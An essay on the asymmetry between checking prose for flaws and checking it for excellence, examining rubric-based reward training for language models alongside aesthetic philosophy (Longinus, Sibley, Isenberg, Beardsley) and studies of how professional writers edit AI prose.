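# The asymmetry between checking for writing flaws and checking for literary excellence

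## The claim that flaws can be checked and excellence cannot

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now train them partly with rubrics, which are lists of criteria. The model writes something, a second model scores it against the rubric, and the training makes writing that scored well more likely. Applying this method to prose raises an old problem, which is that an editor can usually say what is wrong with a text, but it is much harder, and perhaps impossible, to say in advance what would make one excellent.

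> Marta unlocked the bakery at four and found it empty. It was cold as ice. She lit the ovens, weighed the flour and kneaded the dough with her hands, pressing and working it by hand. At the next table her brother, who had been there since three, was shaping rolls.

> Marta unlocked the bakery at four. It was cold inside, so she lit the ovens. She weighed the flour and kneaded the dough for ten minutes. Outside, the street was dark. By six the bread was ready, and the first customers came in.

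The passage with the brother in it has three flaws, and most readers would underline the same ones. "Cold as ice" is a cliché, "pressing and working it by hand" is padding, and the bakery can't be empty if the brother has been there since three. The other passage has nothing to underline, but it still isn't good, and it's unclear what an editor should ask for. The editor might ask for a fresh image, but the writer could then add "The flour smelled of thunder", which is arguably fresh but makes the passage worse.

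The claim is that people can list flaws and point to them, but the merits of excellent prose are hard to list. If that's right, training a model on checklists should improve its worst writing but leave its best writing about the same.

Some engineers already build on this asymmetry. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), Ikezogwo and colleagues worked on software that edits a photograph to show a person in a different garment. Because many different results can be right, they rewarded the software for making fewer errors instead of for meeting a list of requirements. Even errors were awkward to count. When the judging model had to write each error out, it found none in 24.5% of the images and as many as 26 in others. Scoring the errors without listing them gave steadier numbers. The asymmetry does not hold everywhere. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reverse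 for factual answers, where good content is easier to list than the ways an answer can go wrong.

### What "cannot" might mean

People who say that excellence cannot be checked may mean that no list of merits could ever be adequate, or only that nobody has written an adequate one yet. Or they may accept the list but doubt that a language model can judge whether a text meets each criterion. A company that pays novelists to write better criteria is wasting its money if no adequate list is possible, but spending it well if the lists are merely unfinished.

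The view that no list of criteria for excellence is possible comes from an older philosophical argument about whether taste has rules. Teachers know it too, and a writer in Education Week (2019) asked whether anyone could grade Beethoven's Ninth with a rubric. Zou and Xu (2026) give the view a mathematical form in *Creative Quality Alignment*. A system that scores character, plot and tone separately and then adds up the scores treats them as independent, but in a story a character's psychology limits what can plausibly happen next, and that in turn limits the tone. Adding separate scores loses these interactions whatever the weights, much as knowing how many people in a town are tall and how many are left-handed doesn't tell you how many are both. This is a good argument against adding up scores but a weaker one against lists, since a list can include an item on whether the tone suits the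 events, and a judge can read the whole text to answer it.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), gives a broader proof. For any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible measure of true quality that the rubric's score fails to track at all. The proof doesn't show that readers' actual taste is such a measure. It also assumes one list for every task, whereas an editor could write a new list for each story.

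Decent evidence supports the more modest view that today's lists are just bad. Language models write many of them. Chen and colleagues report that replacing machine-written criteria with human-written ones improved judging accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 hard comparisons. The machine-written lists leaned towards surface matters such as format and length. In another test, naively generated criteria cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% with no list to 42.9%.

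People have also written lists of merits for prose, which is evidence against the claim that it can't be done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) include one for a style they call plain narrative. It asks for specific sensory details, strong feeling expressed with restraint, and insight that comes from experience rather than lecturing. Their model's score on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 77.8 to 81.9 after they trained it with a large bank of rubrics. That is a real gain, but an average doesn't show whether the best pieces improved or only the weak ones.

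A criterion such as "contains a fresh image" also requires a judge who can tell fresh from silly. According to Chen and colleagues, automated judges change their verdicts when a criterion is merely reworded, and they tend to favour their own output. Human experts have trouble with rubrics too, so unreliable machines can't be the only explanation. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys assessed answers to 30 real legal tasks, which the researchers had generated at three levels of quality. The attorneys' rubric scores barely recovered the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.150, where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relation. When attorneys instead compared two answers and picked the better one, the correlation was 0.908. On a second measure, taken one judgement at a time, comparison scored 0.669 and still beat the rubrics. These experts could therefore recognise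 quality that their rubric scores did not capture. However, legal answers differ from short stories, and the result leaves open whether the criteria missed something or whether scoring items one by one is a poor way to use an expert.

### How a checklist becomes a training signal

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picking one, and repeating. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The model writes a draft, the draft receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring drafts more likely. This doesn't require a correct answer for the model to learn from, so the results depend heavily on what produces the reward. The usual set-up also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the base model, which is the model before this training, to limit how far the reward can distort it.

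A program can compute the reward for a maths problem by comparing the answer with the correct one, but prose has no correct answer. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes two common substitutes. The first is a reward model. People pick the better of two responses, and developers train a model on many such choices to score any text by how good people would find it. The choices don't record why a response won, and the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting. The second is a rubric applied by a judge. A rubric at least makes the criteria explicit, but judges have biases too, including a preference for longer answers.

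Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked this out for medical and scientific questions. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question, and each criterion carried a weight: 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional, 0.9 if it named a pitfall. They phrased pitfalls as things to avoid, so a response earns points for a flaw's absence in the same way as for a merit's presence. The judge answers yes (1) or no (0) to each criterion, and the rubric reward is

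reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is the judge's 1 or 0. Here is the sum for the bakery, with four criteria and made-up weights. The last column is the dull passage with the thunder sentence added, on the assumption that the judge accepts it as fresh.

| Criterion | Weight | Flawed passage | Dull passage | Dull passage with thunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
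| Avoids clichés | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids contradictions | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Avoids padding | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Contains a fresh image | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rubric reward | 10 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

One silly sentence earns the full score of 1.0, the same as a paragraph by a great novelist would. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same risk in rubrics generally, where excellent responses can easily tie with merely great ones.

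Real systems vary the method. *Writer-R1* (2026), which applies it to open-ended writing, has the judge give each item a whole-number score, then divides the total by the maximum possible. If the scoring fails altogether, the draft gets 0.4. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. That version did best overall in their tests, and Zou and Xu's objection to sums doesn't apply to it because it doesn't add up item scores.

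Much of this work turns rewards into learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model writes several drafts for the same prompt; Gunjal and colleagues used 16. The algorithm makes drafts that score above the group's mean reward more likely and drafts below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the mean, usually after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four drafts about Marta score 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. The mean is 0.6, so before that division the flawed draft gets −0.6, each dull draft gets +0.1 and the thunder draft gets +0.4. The dull drafts become slightly more likely just because they are cleaner than the flawed one. A draft's value here is entirely relative to the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the model learns nothing from a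 group of identical scores.

### Floor and ceiling

The claim predicts different things for a model's worst and best writing, so an average can't test it. The floor is a low percentile of the quality of a model's outputs, such as the 5th, and the ceiling is a high one, such as the 95th. With those percentiles, about 5 outputs in 100 are at or below the floor, and about 5 in 100 are at or above the ceiling. Quality here means the rating that good readers would give, which may differ from the reward. Suppose such readers score 100 pieces from 0 to 10, before training and after two imaginary kinds of training.

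| | Pieces scoring 2 | Scoring 5 | Scoring 6 | Scoring 8 | Mean | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 4.9 | 2 | 8 |
| Weak pieces repaired | 0 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Weak pieces repaired, best pieces flattened | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 5.3 | 5 | 6 |

Repairing the weak pieces raises the mean from 4.9 to 5.5 while the 95th percentile stays at 8, as the claim predicts. Flattening the best pieces as well is worse, but the mean still rises from 4.9 to 5.3, so a benchmark that reports averages would show progress. A writer who generates ten drafts and keeps the best would notice the loss, because a batch of ten contains an 8 about 65% of the time before training and never after the flattening.

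### Complaints that training makes prose mediocre

Critics accuse post-training, which is everything developers do to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot, of roughly this kind of flattening. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, complained early on that people were mistaking the dullness this training produced for the limit of what the models could write. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, made the fuller case in 2025 in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Lambert writes that models occasionally produce a great sentence but seldom several in a row. Style competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty during training, and averaging the preferences of many users suppresses quirks. The people who produce training data are often paid per item, which gives them little reason to spend time on a rich answer.

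Lambert's explanation is only partly about checking. Lambert says that writing quality is hard to measure, but also that there is little money in it and that no company will give up maths or coding ability to get it. In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly blamed GPT-5.2's poor writing on the decision to put coding and reasoning first, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Not everyone would agree that current AI prose is even competent. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald found that leading models overuse constructions known to slow readers down, such as verbs made out of nouns.

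All this makes mediocre AI prose rather poor evidence for the asymmetry, since we would see it if excellence were hard to check but also if nobody had tried to produce it. In *Will A.I. writing ever be good?*, Read makes the second point about a rival theory, which blames next-word prediction. Read says we don't know whether that theory is true because nobody has really tried to build a model that is great at writing. Lambert doesn't think the problem is unsolvable either, given enough time. At least one new laboratory has since tried, on the theory that the sameness of AI prose comes from training. The reviewer in Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) found its writing less predictable but not necessarily better.

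## The philosophical argument that merits follow no rules

### Flawless mediocrity

In *On the Sublime* (translated by W. H. Fyfe, 1927), the ancient Greek author traditionally called Longinus, whose identity is uncertain, answers a rival named Caecilius. Caecilius had ranked the orator Lysias above Plato because Lysias never made a mistake and Plato made many. Longinus thought Caecilius had the facts wrong, but he also used the dispute to ask whether it is better to write with grandeur and a few flaws, or to write correctly throughout and never rise above the mediocre.

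Longinus compares pairs of authors to argue that a great writer with flaws is better than a flawless lesser one. He thinks anyone would rather be Homer than Apollonius, though Apollonius wrote an epic without mistakes. He considers Archilochus a greater poet than Eratosthenes, even though Archilochus includes a lot of irrelevant material and Eratosthenes' short poem *Erigone* has no faults. Bacchylides and Ion of Chios are always elegant, while Pindar and Sophocles sometimes fall flat, but Longinus says no sane person would trade *Oedipus* for everything Ion wrote.

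Longinus argues that great writers make errors because they aim high, while writers of modest gifts avoid errors because they never take that risk. If he is right, an editor who punishes every error may teach a writer to stop taking the risks that produce merits. But Longinus also says that all the faults of Homer, Demosthenes and Plato combined don't amount to a ten-thousandth part of their excellence. By that estimate, marking Homer down for every flaw on a checklist would barely lower his standing.

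Longinus's comparison of two orators, Hypereides and Demosthenes, is a harder case for anyone who scores writing. Hypereides has wit, charm, characterisation, pathos and a gift for storytelling. Demosthenes has none of these, and when he tries to be funny, people laugh at him rather than at his jokes. Longinus still ranks him first for his overwhelming intensity. A rubric with one point for each of these six merits would give Hypereides 5 out of 6 and Demosthenes 1. If intensity were worth 10 points, Demosthenes would win by 10 to 5. But then any ranting speaker who passes as intense would tie with Demosthenes, just as the thunder sentence tied with a great novelist.

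None of this means that merits follow no rules. Longinus didn't think so either, and most of the treatise is about technique. Near the end, Longinus declines to list the ingredients of bad style, saying that the book has already covered those of good style and that the bad ones are generally their opposites. This reverses the modern claim, because Longinus lists the merits and leaves readers to infer the flaws. Longinus does observe that readers remember faults and soon forget beauties, which would make flaws easier to list even if merits followed rules just as closely.

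### Why no description is enough

The argument about rules came much later, in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) by the British philosopher Frank Sibley. The paper starts by distinguishing two kinds of remark. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a novel has many characters and deals with life in a manufacturing town, but it takes taste to see that the characters never come to life. By taste, Sibley means an ability to notice things rather than a liking for them, and he calls words that require this ability aesthetic terms. They include "vivid", "balanced" and "moving", as well as "trite" and "lifeless".

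Aesthetic qualities depend on plainer ones. A picture may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines, and a good critic can often point this out. Sibley's question is whether the dependence follows rules, and the answer comes from a comparison with words that do have rules of some sort:

- "Square" has strict conditions, namely four equal sides and four right angles.
- "Intelligent" is looser. There is no one thing that every intelligent person can do, but being good at chess only ever counts towards intelligence, and a person with enough such abilities undeniably is intelligent.
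- "Contract" has exceptions. An offer and an acceptance make a valid contract unless something such as fraud or duress voids it, so if nothing voids it, there is a contract.

"Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. Suppose someone describes a vase you haven't seen as pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled. It may be delicate, but it may also be insipid or anaemic, because those qualities come from much the same colours and shapes, or it may have no particular character. A longer description wouldn't settle which, and neither would an assurance that the vase has none of the features that usually spoil delicacy. Some features don't even count consistently for or against a work, since regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

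Sibley thinks that no description, however precise, would give us rules for merit. Even if we had a name for every shade, the exact colour that makes one picture delicate could spoil another.

Sibley allows that a description can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting that consists of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on pale fawn cannot be garish. I don't think this shows an asymmetry between flaws and merits, since garishness is normally a fault and the description has ruled it out. If Sibley is right about aesthetic terms in general, no description can guarantee that a text is trite or lifeless. The only real support for the asymmetry is in a footnote, where Sibley concedes that a few terms, "especially negative ones", may be exceptions. A face with one rheumy eye, the other missing, a warty nose and a greenish pallor perhaps has to be ugly, but Sibley considers such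 cases marginal.

Sibley also imagines a man without taste who studies examples and works out rules for "delicate". By guessing intelligently, he often uses the word correctly, but a slight change in the object could make his rules fail. A developer might accept a judge that only guesses, if it guesses well. The slight changes are a bigger worry, because training changes the drafts, and rules that fitted the old drafts may not fit the new ones.

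According to this argument, no list of countable features in a rubric can guarantee that a passage is vivid. A rubric can still include an item on whether the passage is vivid, or whether it expresses strong feeling with restraint, but such an item already contains an aesthetic term, so the judge needs taste to apply it.

### Reasons that only work afterwards

Even if the judge has taste and correctly finds the passage vivid, concluding that the passage is good takes a further step, which Sibley's 1959 paper leaves aside. The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg had already attacked that step in *Critical Communication* (1949), which Avcı (2022) examines in *On the Defensibility of Aesthetic Judgments*. Isenberg divides a critic's supposed argument into three parts: a verdict (this poem is good), a reason (it has a certain quality) and a norm (any work with that quality is to that extent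 good). The verdict follows only if the norm is true, and Isenberg thinks critics never have such a norm. He claims that criticism contains no purely descriptive statement of which one would say beforehand, "If it is true, I shall like that work so much the better." Kant had been blunter, writing that if a poem displeased him and somebody cited the rules of famous critics in its favour, "I will stop my ears, listen to no reasons and arguments".

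Critics still give reasons for their judgments, and these can help people notice what is in a work. Isenberg's example is Ludwig Goldscheider's remark about El Greco's painting *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. Goldscheider points to a wavelike outline that runs steeply up and down around a monk on the left, curves around two saints, and rises and falls again around a priest on the right. Nobody infers from this that paintings with wavy outlines are good. Viewers learn where to look and can then see for themselves what Goldscheider saw. Complaints can work in the same way. A reader who has been vaguely bored by a book may recognise the boredom on reading a critic's complaint about its endless sentences and repetitious diction.

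Goldscheider was describing a painting that already existed, whereas people normally write a rubric before the model writes the draft. Even a rubric made for one story therefore cannot point to a particular line in it. Isenberg's account is quite compatible with a judge that reads a draft and then explains what is good about it, but it counts against criteria fixed in advance.

Isenberg may have overstated his case. Sibley agreed with much of it but called the sweeping claim about all the world's criticism "highly questionable". The claim also covers only purely descriptive statements. "The dialogue is vivid" isn't purely descriptive, and many readers would say beforehand that vivid dialogue would make them like a story better.

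### Beardsley's three criteria

Monroe Beardsley, another American philosopher, thought critics do have norms, but very general ones. He accepted that a specific feature can help one work and harm another. For example, exact perspective is a merit in a Rembrandt etching, while its absence is a merit in a Cézanne still life. But he found three more basic features that matter in every art: unity, complexity and intensity. A critic may fault a play for covering thirty years because so long a span makes it less unified. The play might still be good despite this flaw.

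According to Avcı, the defence of these three criteria is that works of art can produce aesthetic experience, that better works can produce more of it, and that unity, complexity and intensity increase the amount. Avcı describes the criteria as general tendencies. In *Consistency, Conversational Implicatures and the Generality of Critical Reasons*, Jovanović (2015) attributes a stronger view to Beardsley's 1962 paper, that an increase in any one of the three always improves a work, provided the other two don't fall.

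If so, a rubric for excellence would need only three lines. They would even help in judging the dull bakery passage from the introduction. "The flour smelled of thunder" arguably makes the passage more intense, but it is unrelated to the rest, so Beardsley could say that the loss of unity outweighs the gain. That seems a decent diagnosis. However, somebody has to notice the disunity and decide that it outweighs the intensity, and "unified" is the first word on Sibley's list of terms that require taste to apply.

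Sibley answered Beardsley in a later paper, *General Criteria and Reasons in Aesthetics*. According to Jovanović, Sibley's main objection was that a work of art is an organic whole whose properties interact, much as Zou and Xu say of character, plot and tone. A novel can be psychologically persuasive, epic in scope and politically insightful, and still not be good. Unity and complexity don't guarantee merit either, because they also interact with the work's other properties.

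Yet Sibley agreed with Beardsley in rejecting the view that any reason for praising one work could equally be a reason for faulting another. Some properties inherently tend to count for or against a work. A critic who calls a novel true to life needs no further explanation for this to count as praise, and the same holds for criticising its characters as stereotypes. "The melody is wonderful because it is so slow" does need explaining, since slowness is in itself neither a merit nor a flaw. A critic also has to explain why a property that usually counts as a merit is a flaw in a particular work, or the reverse.

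Philosophers disagree about how much of a rule this leaves. Anna Bergqvist thinks Sibley believed that reasons don't carry over from one work to the next. Jovanović rejects that reading, but admits that any rule built on Sibley's view would amount to "The canon X holds, except when it does not". Bender thinks the directions come from history, because these properties have regularly appeared in good works. Bender's view is the most encouraging for anyone who trains models, because a model can learn that regularity. It would then judge typical works correctly but be unreliable about unusual ones.

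*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* is more pessimistic than any of them. It extends Sibley's thesis to comparisons and concludes that we have no rational basis for ranking even very similar works, because their qualities are incommensurable. That may be right, but readers could still agree that Sophocles is better than Ion without being able to justify it. A reward model learns from people's choices, so it depends more on whether people agree than on whether they can justify their judgements.

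### Flaws have exceptions too

Sibley's later account treats flaws and merits alike. "Stereotyped" counts against a work by default, just as "true to life" counts in its favor, and context can overturn both. The asymmetry therefore needs some other support, and the obvious candidate is that flaws are often local. An editor can underline "pressing and working it by hand" without reading the rest of the page. Merits more often depend on the whole. Longinus compares a grand passage to a human body, whose members have no value apart from one another. This is only a tendency, because some flaws also depend on more than one sentence. The contradiction about Marta's brother takes two sentences to produce, and monotony may take a whole chapter.

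Even something that is usually a local flaw can be right in context. Caecilius seems to have favoured a limit of two or at most three metaphors together, and Longinus replies with a passage in which Demosthenes, carried along by anger at traitors, uses many more. Longinus also thinks the effect of common words depends on the subject. He defends the historian Theopompus for the coarse remark that Philip of Macedon had a talent for "stomaching things", but attacks him for spoiling a splendid description of the Persian king's baggage by mentioning bags and sacks. Outright errors can have a purpose as well. Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* opens with pages of misspellings because the narrator can't spell.

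The flawed bakery passage in the introduction contained the sentence "It was cold as ice." Here it is again:

> Every day at noon Marta's father came home from the bakery, and her mother asked how it had been. "It was cold as ice," he said, even in August. The week after his funeral Marta opened up alone and propped the door open because of the heat. At noon her mother put out the soup and asked how it had been. "It was cold as ice," Marta said.

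In the bakery passage, the narrator is reporting a temperature, and "It was cold" would do that better. At the table, Marta is giving her mother the answer her father always gave, not reporting a temperature. A fresher comparison would ruin the ending, because her mother wouldn't recognise it. A checker using a strict flaw list could mark Marta's sentence down three times for features that make it work: it is a stock comparison, it is a repetition, and it contradicts what the narrator has just said about the heat.

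The better an exception to the criterion fits the cases we want to protect, the more taste the judge needs to apply it. If the criterion allowed all clichés in dialogue, Marta's brother could say "It's cold as ice in here", and the line would pass despite being no better than before. Allowing clichés only when a character has a good reason to use them fits those cases better, but the judge then has to decide whether the reason is good. Jovanović's complaint about rules for merits therefore applies to rules for flaws as well.

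The remaining asymmetry is mostly a difference in how often each check is right. A judge with no taste will probably be right most of the time if it marks down every cliché in ordinary prose, but if it rewards every unusual comparison, it will reward many bad ones, such as flour that smells of thunder. I find this plausible, but it's a claim about frequency, and no argument from aesthetics can establish it.

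### What a clean checklist proves

Freedom from flaws is not *sufficient* for excellence, because a text can have no flaws and still not be excellent. The dull bakery passage is one example, and if Longinus is right, Apollonius's whole epic is another.

Whether freedom from flaws is *necessary* for excellence depends on what counts as a flaw. If a flaw is anything of a kind that appears on the list, such as a cliché or a contradiction, then it clearly isn't necessary, since a good passage can contain several and be better for them. If a flaw is something that makes the text worse, then Marta's last line doesn't contain one, and the requirement looks more reasonable. But Homer fails this stricter test too, since Longinus says that Homer's slips really do offend and still puts him first. An excellent text doesn't have to be perfect, but its flaws must be small beside its merits, and a list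 of flaws doesn't measure the merits.

Passing a checklist of flaws is therefore some evidence that a text isn't bad, but very little evidence that it's excellent. A failed item is a reason to look again, and a reward that penalises it automatically will also penalise the rare draft that breaks the rule well. How rare such drafts are depends on who is writing. A cliché in a careful novelist's work may well be deliberate, but in a chatbot's draft it usually isn't, so a list of flaws drawn from AI prose is more likely to be right about AI prose than about Homer.

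## The flaws professional writers find in AI prose

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, paid eight writers with graduate training in creative writing to edit paragraphs written by language models. Each writer received 25 paragraphs, highlighted whatever needed fixing, rewrote it and labelled the problem in their own words. Together they made about 1,600 edits to 200 paragraphs and used 50 different labels.

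### From fifty labels to seven

Many of the labels overlapped. For example, one writer put "Show don't tell" where another put "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers sorted the labels separately, then compared their groups and merged them. They kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had used a label in it, which left out about 5% of the labels. Here are the seven remaining categories, with made-up examples from Marta's bakery.

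| Category | What the writers objected to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | A phrase or image that has lost its force through overuse | Marta's brother slept like a log. |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Telling readers what they already know or can work out | Marta slammed the oven door. She was angry. |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that draws attention to itself and conveys little | The dough sighed beneath her palms like a pale and patient moon. |
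| Poor sentence structure | Run-on, tangled or badly joined sentences | Marta lit the ovens, the flour was late, her brother had the van, which needed petrol, and it was Monday. |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where readers need something particular | Marta sold many kinds of bread to all sorts of people. |
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Words that are wrong, unclear or unnatural in context | Marta seemed to commence the slicing of the loaf. |
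| Tense inconsistency | Shifts between past and present for no reason | Marta locked the door and counts the money. |

Without this kind of merging, a list of complaints soon becomes unwieldy. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists the reasons people give for thinking that a text is AI-generated, with separate entries for "florid prose", "flowery", "wordy" and "verbose prose". Some of the reasons are circular, such as "LLM-like language", which may well be correct but gives an editor nothing to fix.

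Six of the seven categories cover problems on the page that an editor can cut or repair. The other, "Lack of specificity and detail", covers missing merits, so the list isn't purely one of flaws. The labels grouped under it include "Creating a scene", "Adding Voice" and "Deepening internality", which means giving a character more of an inner life. An editor could apply this category to the dull bakery passage from the introduction, which had nothing else to underline.

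But asking for detail is no safer than asking for a fresh image. In one of the paragraphs, a woman is so tired from long days at work that she ignores a sound that gets louder every night. The writer who edited it instead had her "lying like blanched spinach in her IKEA bed." The edit is specific, but whether it is good is a matter of taste.

### The LAMP corpus

After fixing the categories, the researchers repeated the exercise on a larger scale, starting from published paragraphs. Of these, 815 were fiction from the New Yorker, and the rest were travel writing, food writing, personal essays and advice columns. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing instruction, and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B) each answered a third of the instructions. This produced 1,057 paragraphs averaging 205 words. Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to them, between seven and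 eight per paragraph. The researchers called the result LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished". *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes how they later trained reward models on a version of it.

This time the writers had to choose one of the seven categories for each edit, or choose "Other" and name the problem themselves. They chose "Other" 10 times in 8,035, and when the researchers asked, they agreed that nothing was missing. The categories seem to cover the edits very well, though choosing a listed category is easier than inventing one, and the researchers had trained the writers on the list beforehand. The software also required writers to select some words before they could flag a problem. A writer who thought that a paragraph had no point, or that it needed a joke, had nothing in particular to select. The seven categories therefore cover what writers fix when they edit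 AI paragraphs line by line, but perhaps not everything they would like to change.

Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The other three categories, which included requests for missing detail, made up the remaining 17%. The writers found more than one cliché per paragraph, even though the prompt had told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The proportions were similar for all three models. Newer models have long since replaced these three, so the percentages describe the flaws in AI prose from 2024.

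Some of the problems were regular enough to search for. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs. The models also overused certain grammatical patterns. The writers edited the pattern behind "a mix of pride and" and "a pang of nostalgia and" 54% of the time, but the one behind "the fabric of daily life" only 27% of the time. A program that flagged every instance would therefore have flagged phrases the writers had left alone 46% of the time for the first pattern and 73% for the second. One of these patterns matches ordinary phrases such as "breakfast of bread and jam" as well as phrases that sound like a chatbot, such as "mix of desperation and resolve".

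The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing it. Because one writer's typical starting score was 7 and another's was 2, the researchers rescaled the scores before averaging them. The unedited fiction averaged 4.5, and the unedited non-fiction averaged 5.0 for Llama and 5.2 for the other two models.

Writers are hardly neutral when they score their own edits, so a separate test gives better evidence of the effect of editing. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they had not seen before: the original, another writer's edit and an automatic edit. The writers' edits had an average rank of about 1.5 and the originals about 2.5, where 1 is best. The human edit came first 65% of the time, and the original came last 60% of the time. Fixing the listed problems clearly improved these paragraphs, but we can't tell from a ranking whether the edited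 versions were good, because it only compares them with each other and the original.

Paragraphs that began with a score of 2 received 10.2 edits on average, while those that began with 10 received 2.4. Clichés and awkward wording became rarer as scores rose, but writers asked for missing detail about as often in paragraphs they liked as in ones they disliked. This is roughly what you would expect if good AI paragraphs have fewer flaws but still lack merits. Unnecessary exposition doesn't fit this pattern, because it is plainly a flaw and it also stayed constant.

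### Same sentence, different complaint

A list is of limited use if two editors using it mark different things. To test this, three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3.

The researchers measured overlap with span-level precision, the share of characters marked by one person that another person also marked. Suppose one editor underlines "kneaded the dough with her hands, pressing and working it by hand" in the flawed bakery passage, and another underlines only "pressing and working it by hand". The longer mark contains all of the shorter one, so the shorter mark's precision is 1.0. Only 31 of the longer mark's 65 characters are in the shorter one, so its precision is 0.48.

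The three writers' agreement averaged 0.57, which is decent for people who were free to underline anything. It fell to 0.23 when the researchers counted an overlap only if both writers had also chosen the same category.

For example, all three writers objected to a description of some numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and one called it unnecessary exposition. Both labels fit, since a stock comparison usually tells readers something they could have worked out. The writers also fixed it differently. One cut the phrase, another kept only the plain statement that the numbers stared back, and the third had the numbers "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height".

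The disagreement about what to call a flaw is fairly harmless for an editor, who fixes the sentence either way. It matters more for a rubric with separate items for clichés and padding. A judge might take points off under one item, the other or both, so the same sentence could get different scores.

### When is a flawed text slop?

People who complain about AI prose often call all of it slop rather than sorting its flaws into categories. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), the word dates from about 1400, comes from older words for dung and slime, and later came to mean animal feed and refuse. In the 2010s, users of forums such as 4chan applied it to lazy films and other culture. In June 2025, Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for very low-quality internet content, especially when made by AI.

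Kommers and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that slop can be strictly defined and instead offer three typical properties: it looks competent but has little substance, takes almost no effort to make, and suits mass production. A judge that sees only the text can't check how much effort it took or whether it was mass-produced, so a rubric for slop in this sense would always be incomplete.

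Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to define slop by what is on the page. They asked 19 people who worked in fields such as language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy to define the word and list its characteristics. Nine of the 19 mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. The researchers sorted the answers into three themes with seven categories:

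- Information utility covers density (how much a text conveys for its length) and relevance to the task.
- Information quality covers factual accuracy and bias.
- Style quality covers structure (repetition and formulaic patterns), coherence and tone, which includes wordiness, needless jargon and unnatural phrasing.

This list also includes missing merits. "Bias" includes writing that is too neutral where readers want a point of view, such as a film review that gives the budget and the star rating but no opinion. "Tone" includes a generic voice that lacks character.

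Three professional copy-editors then applied the list to news articles, some written by people and some by AI, and to short AI-written answers to real search queries. They judged whether each text was slop and marked the faulty passages with one or more categories. All three worked on the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their judgments.

The annotators marked similar passages, with pairwise precision of 0.80, 0.67 and 0.64 for the three pairs. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the calculation counts as perfect agreement any passage that neither annotator marked. Still, they suggest that experienced editors who share a guide will usually mark the same passages.

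The annotators barely agreed at all on whether a whole text was slop. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The annotators called 36% of the articles slop on average. Two people who each did so at random would agree 54% of the time, since 0.36² + 0.64² is about 0.54. The annotators' kappas ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, which at that rate of slop corresponds to agreeing on roughly 48% to 59% of the articles.

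Across the three pairs of editors, agreement about the verdict fell from 0.11 to −0.12 as agreement about the faulty passages rose from 0.64 to 0.80. Three pairs are far too few to establish a pattern, but they show that two editors can mark the same sentences and come to opposite conclusions about the text.

The low figures may overstate the disagreement. The annotators gave their verdicts before they marked anything, and might have agreed more if they had given them afterwards. Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, was still poor, at 0.07 to 0.21. On news alone, one pair reached a kappa of 0.29, but another fell to −0.15.

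### What the verdict depended on

The number of marked passages correlated with the verdict at 0.63 across all the texts. The study's instructions may account for part of this correlation, because they told annotators to mark passages if they had answered yes, although annotators could also do so after answering no.

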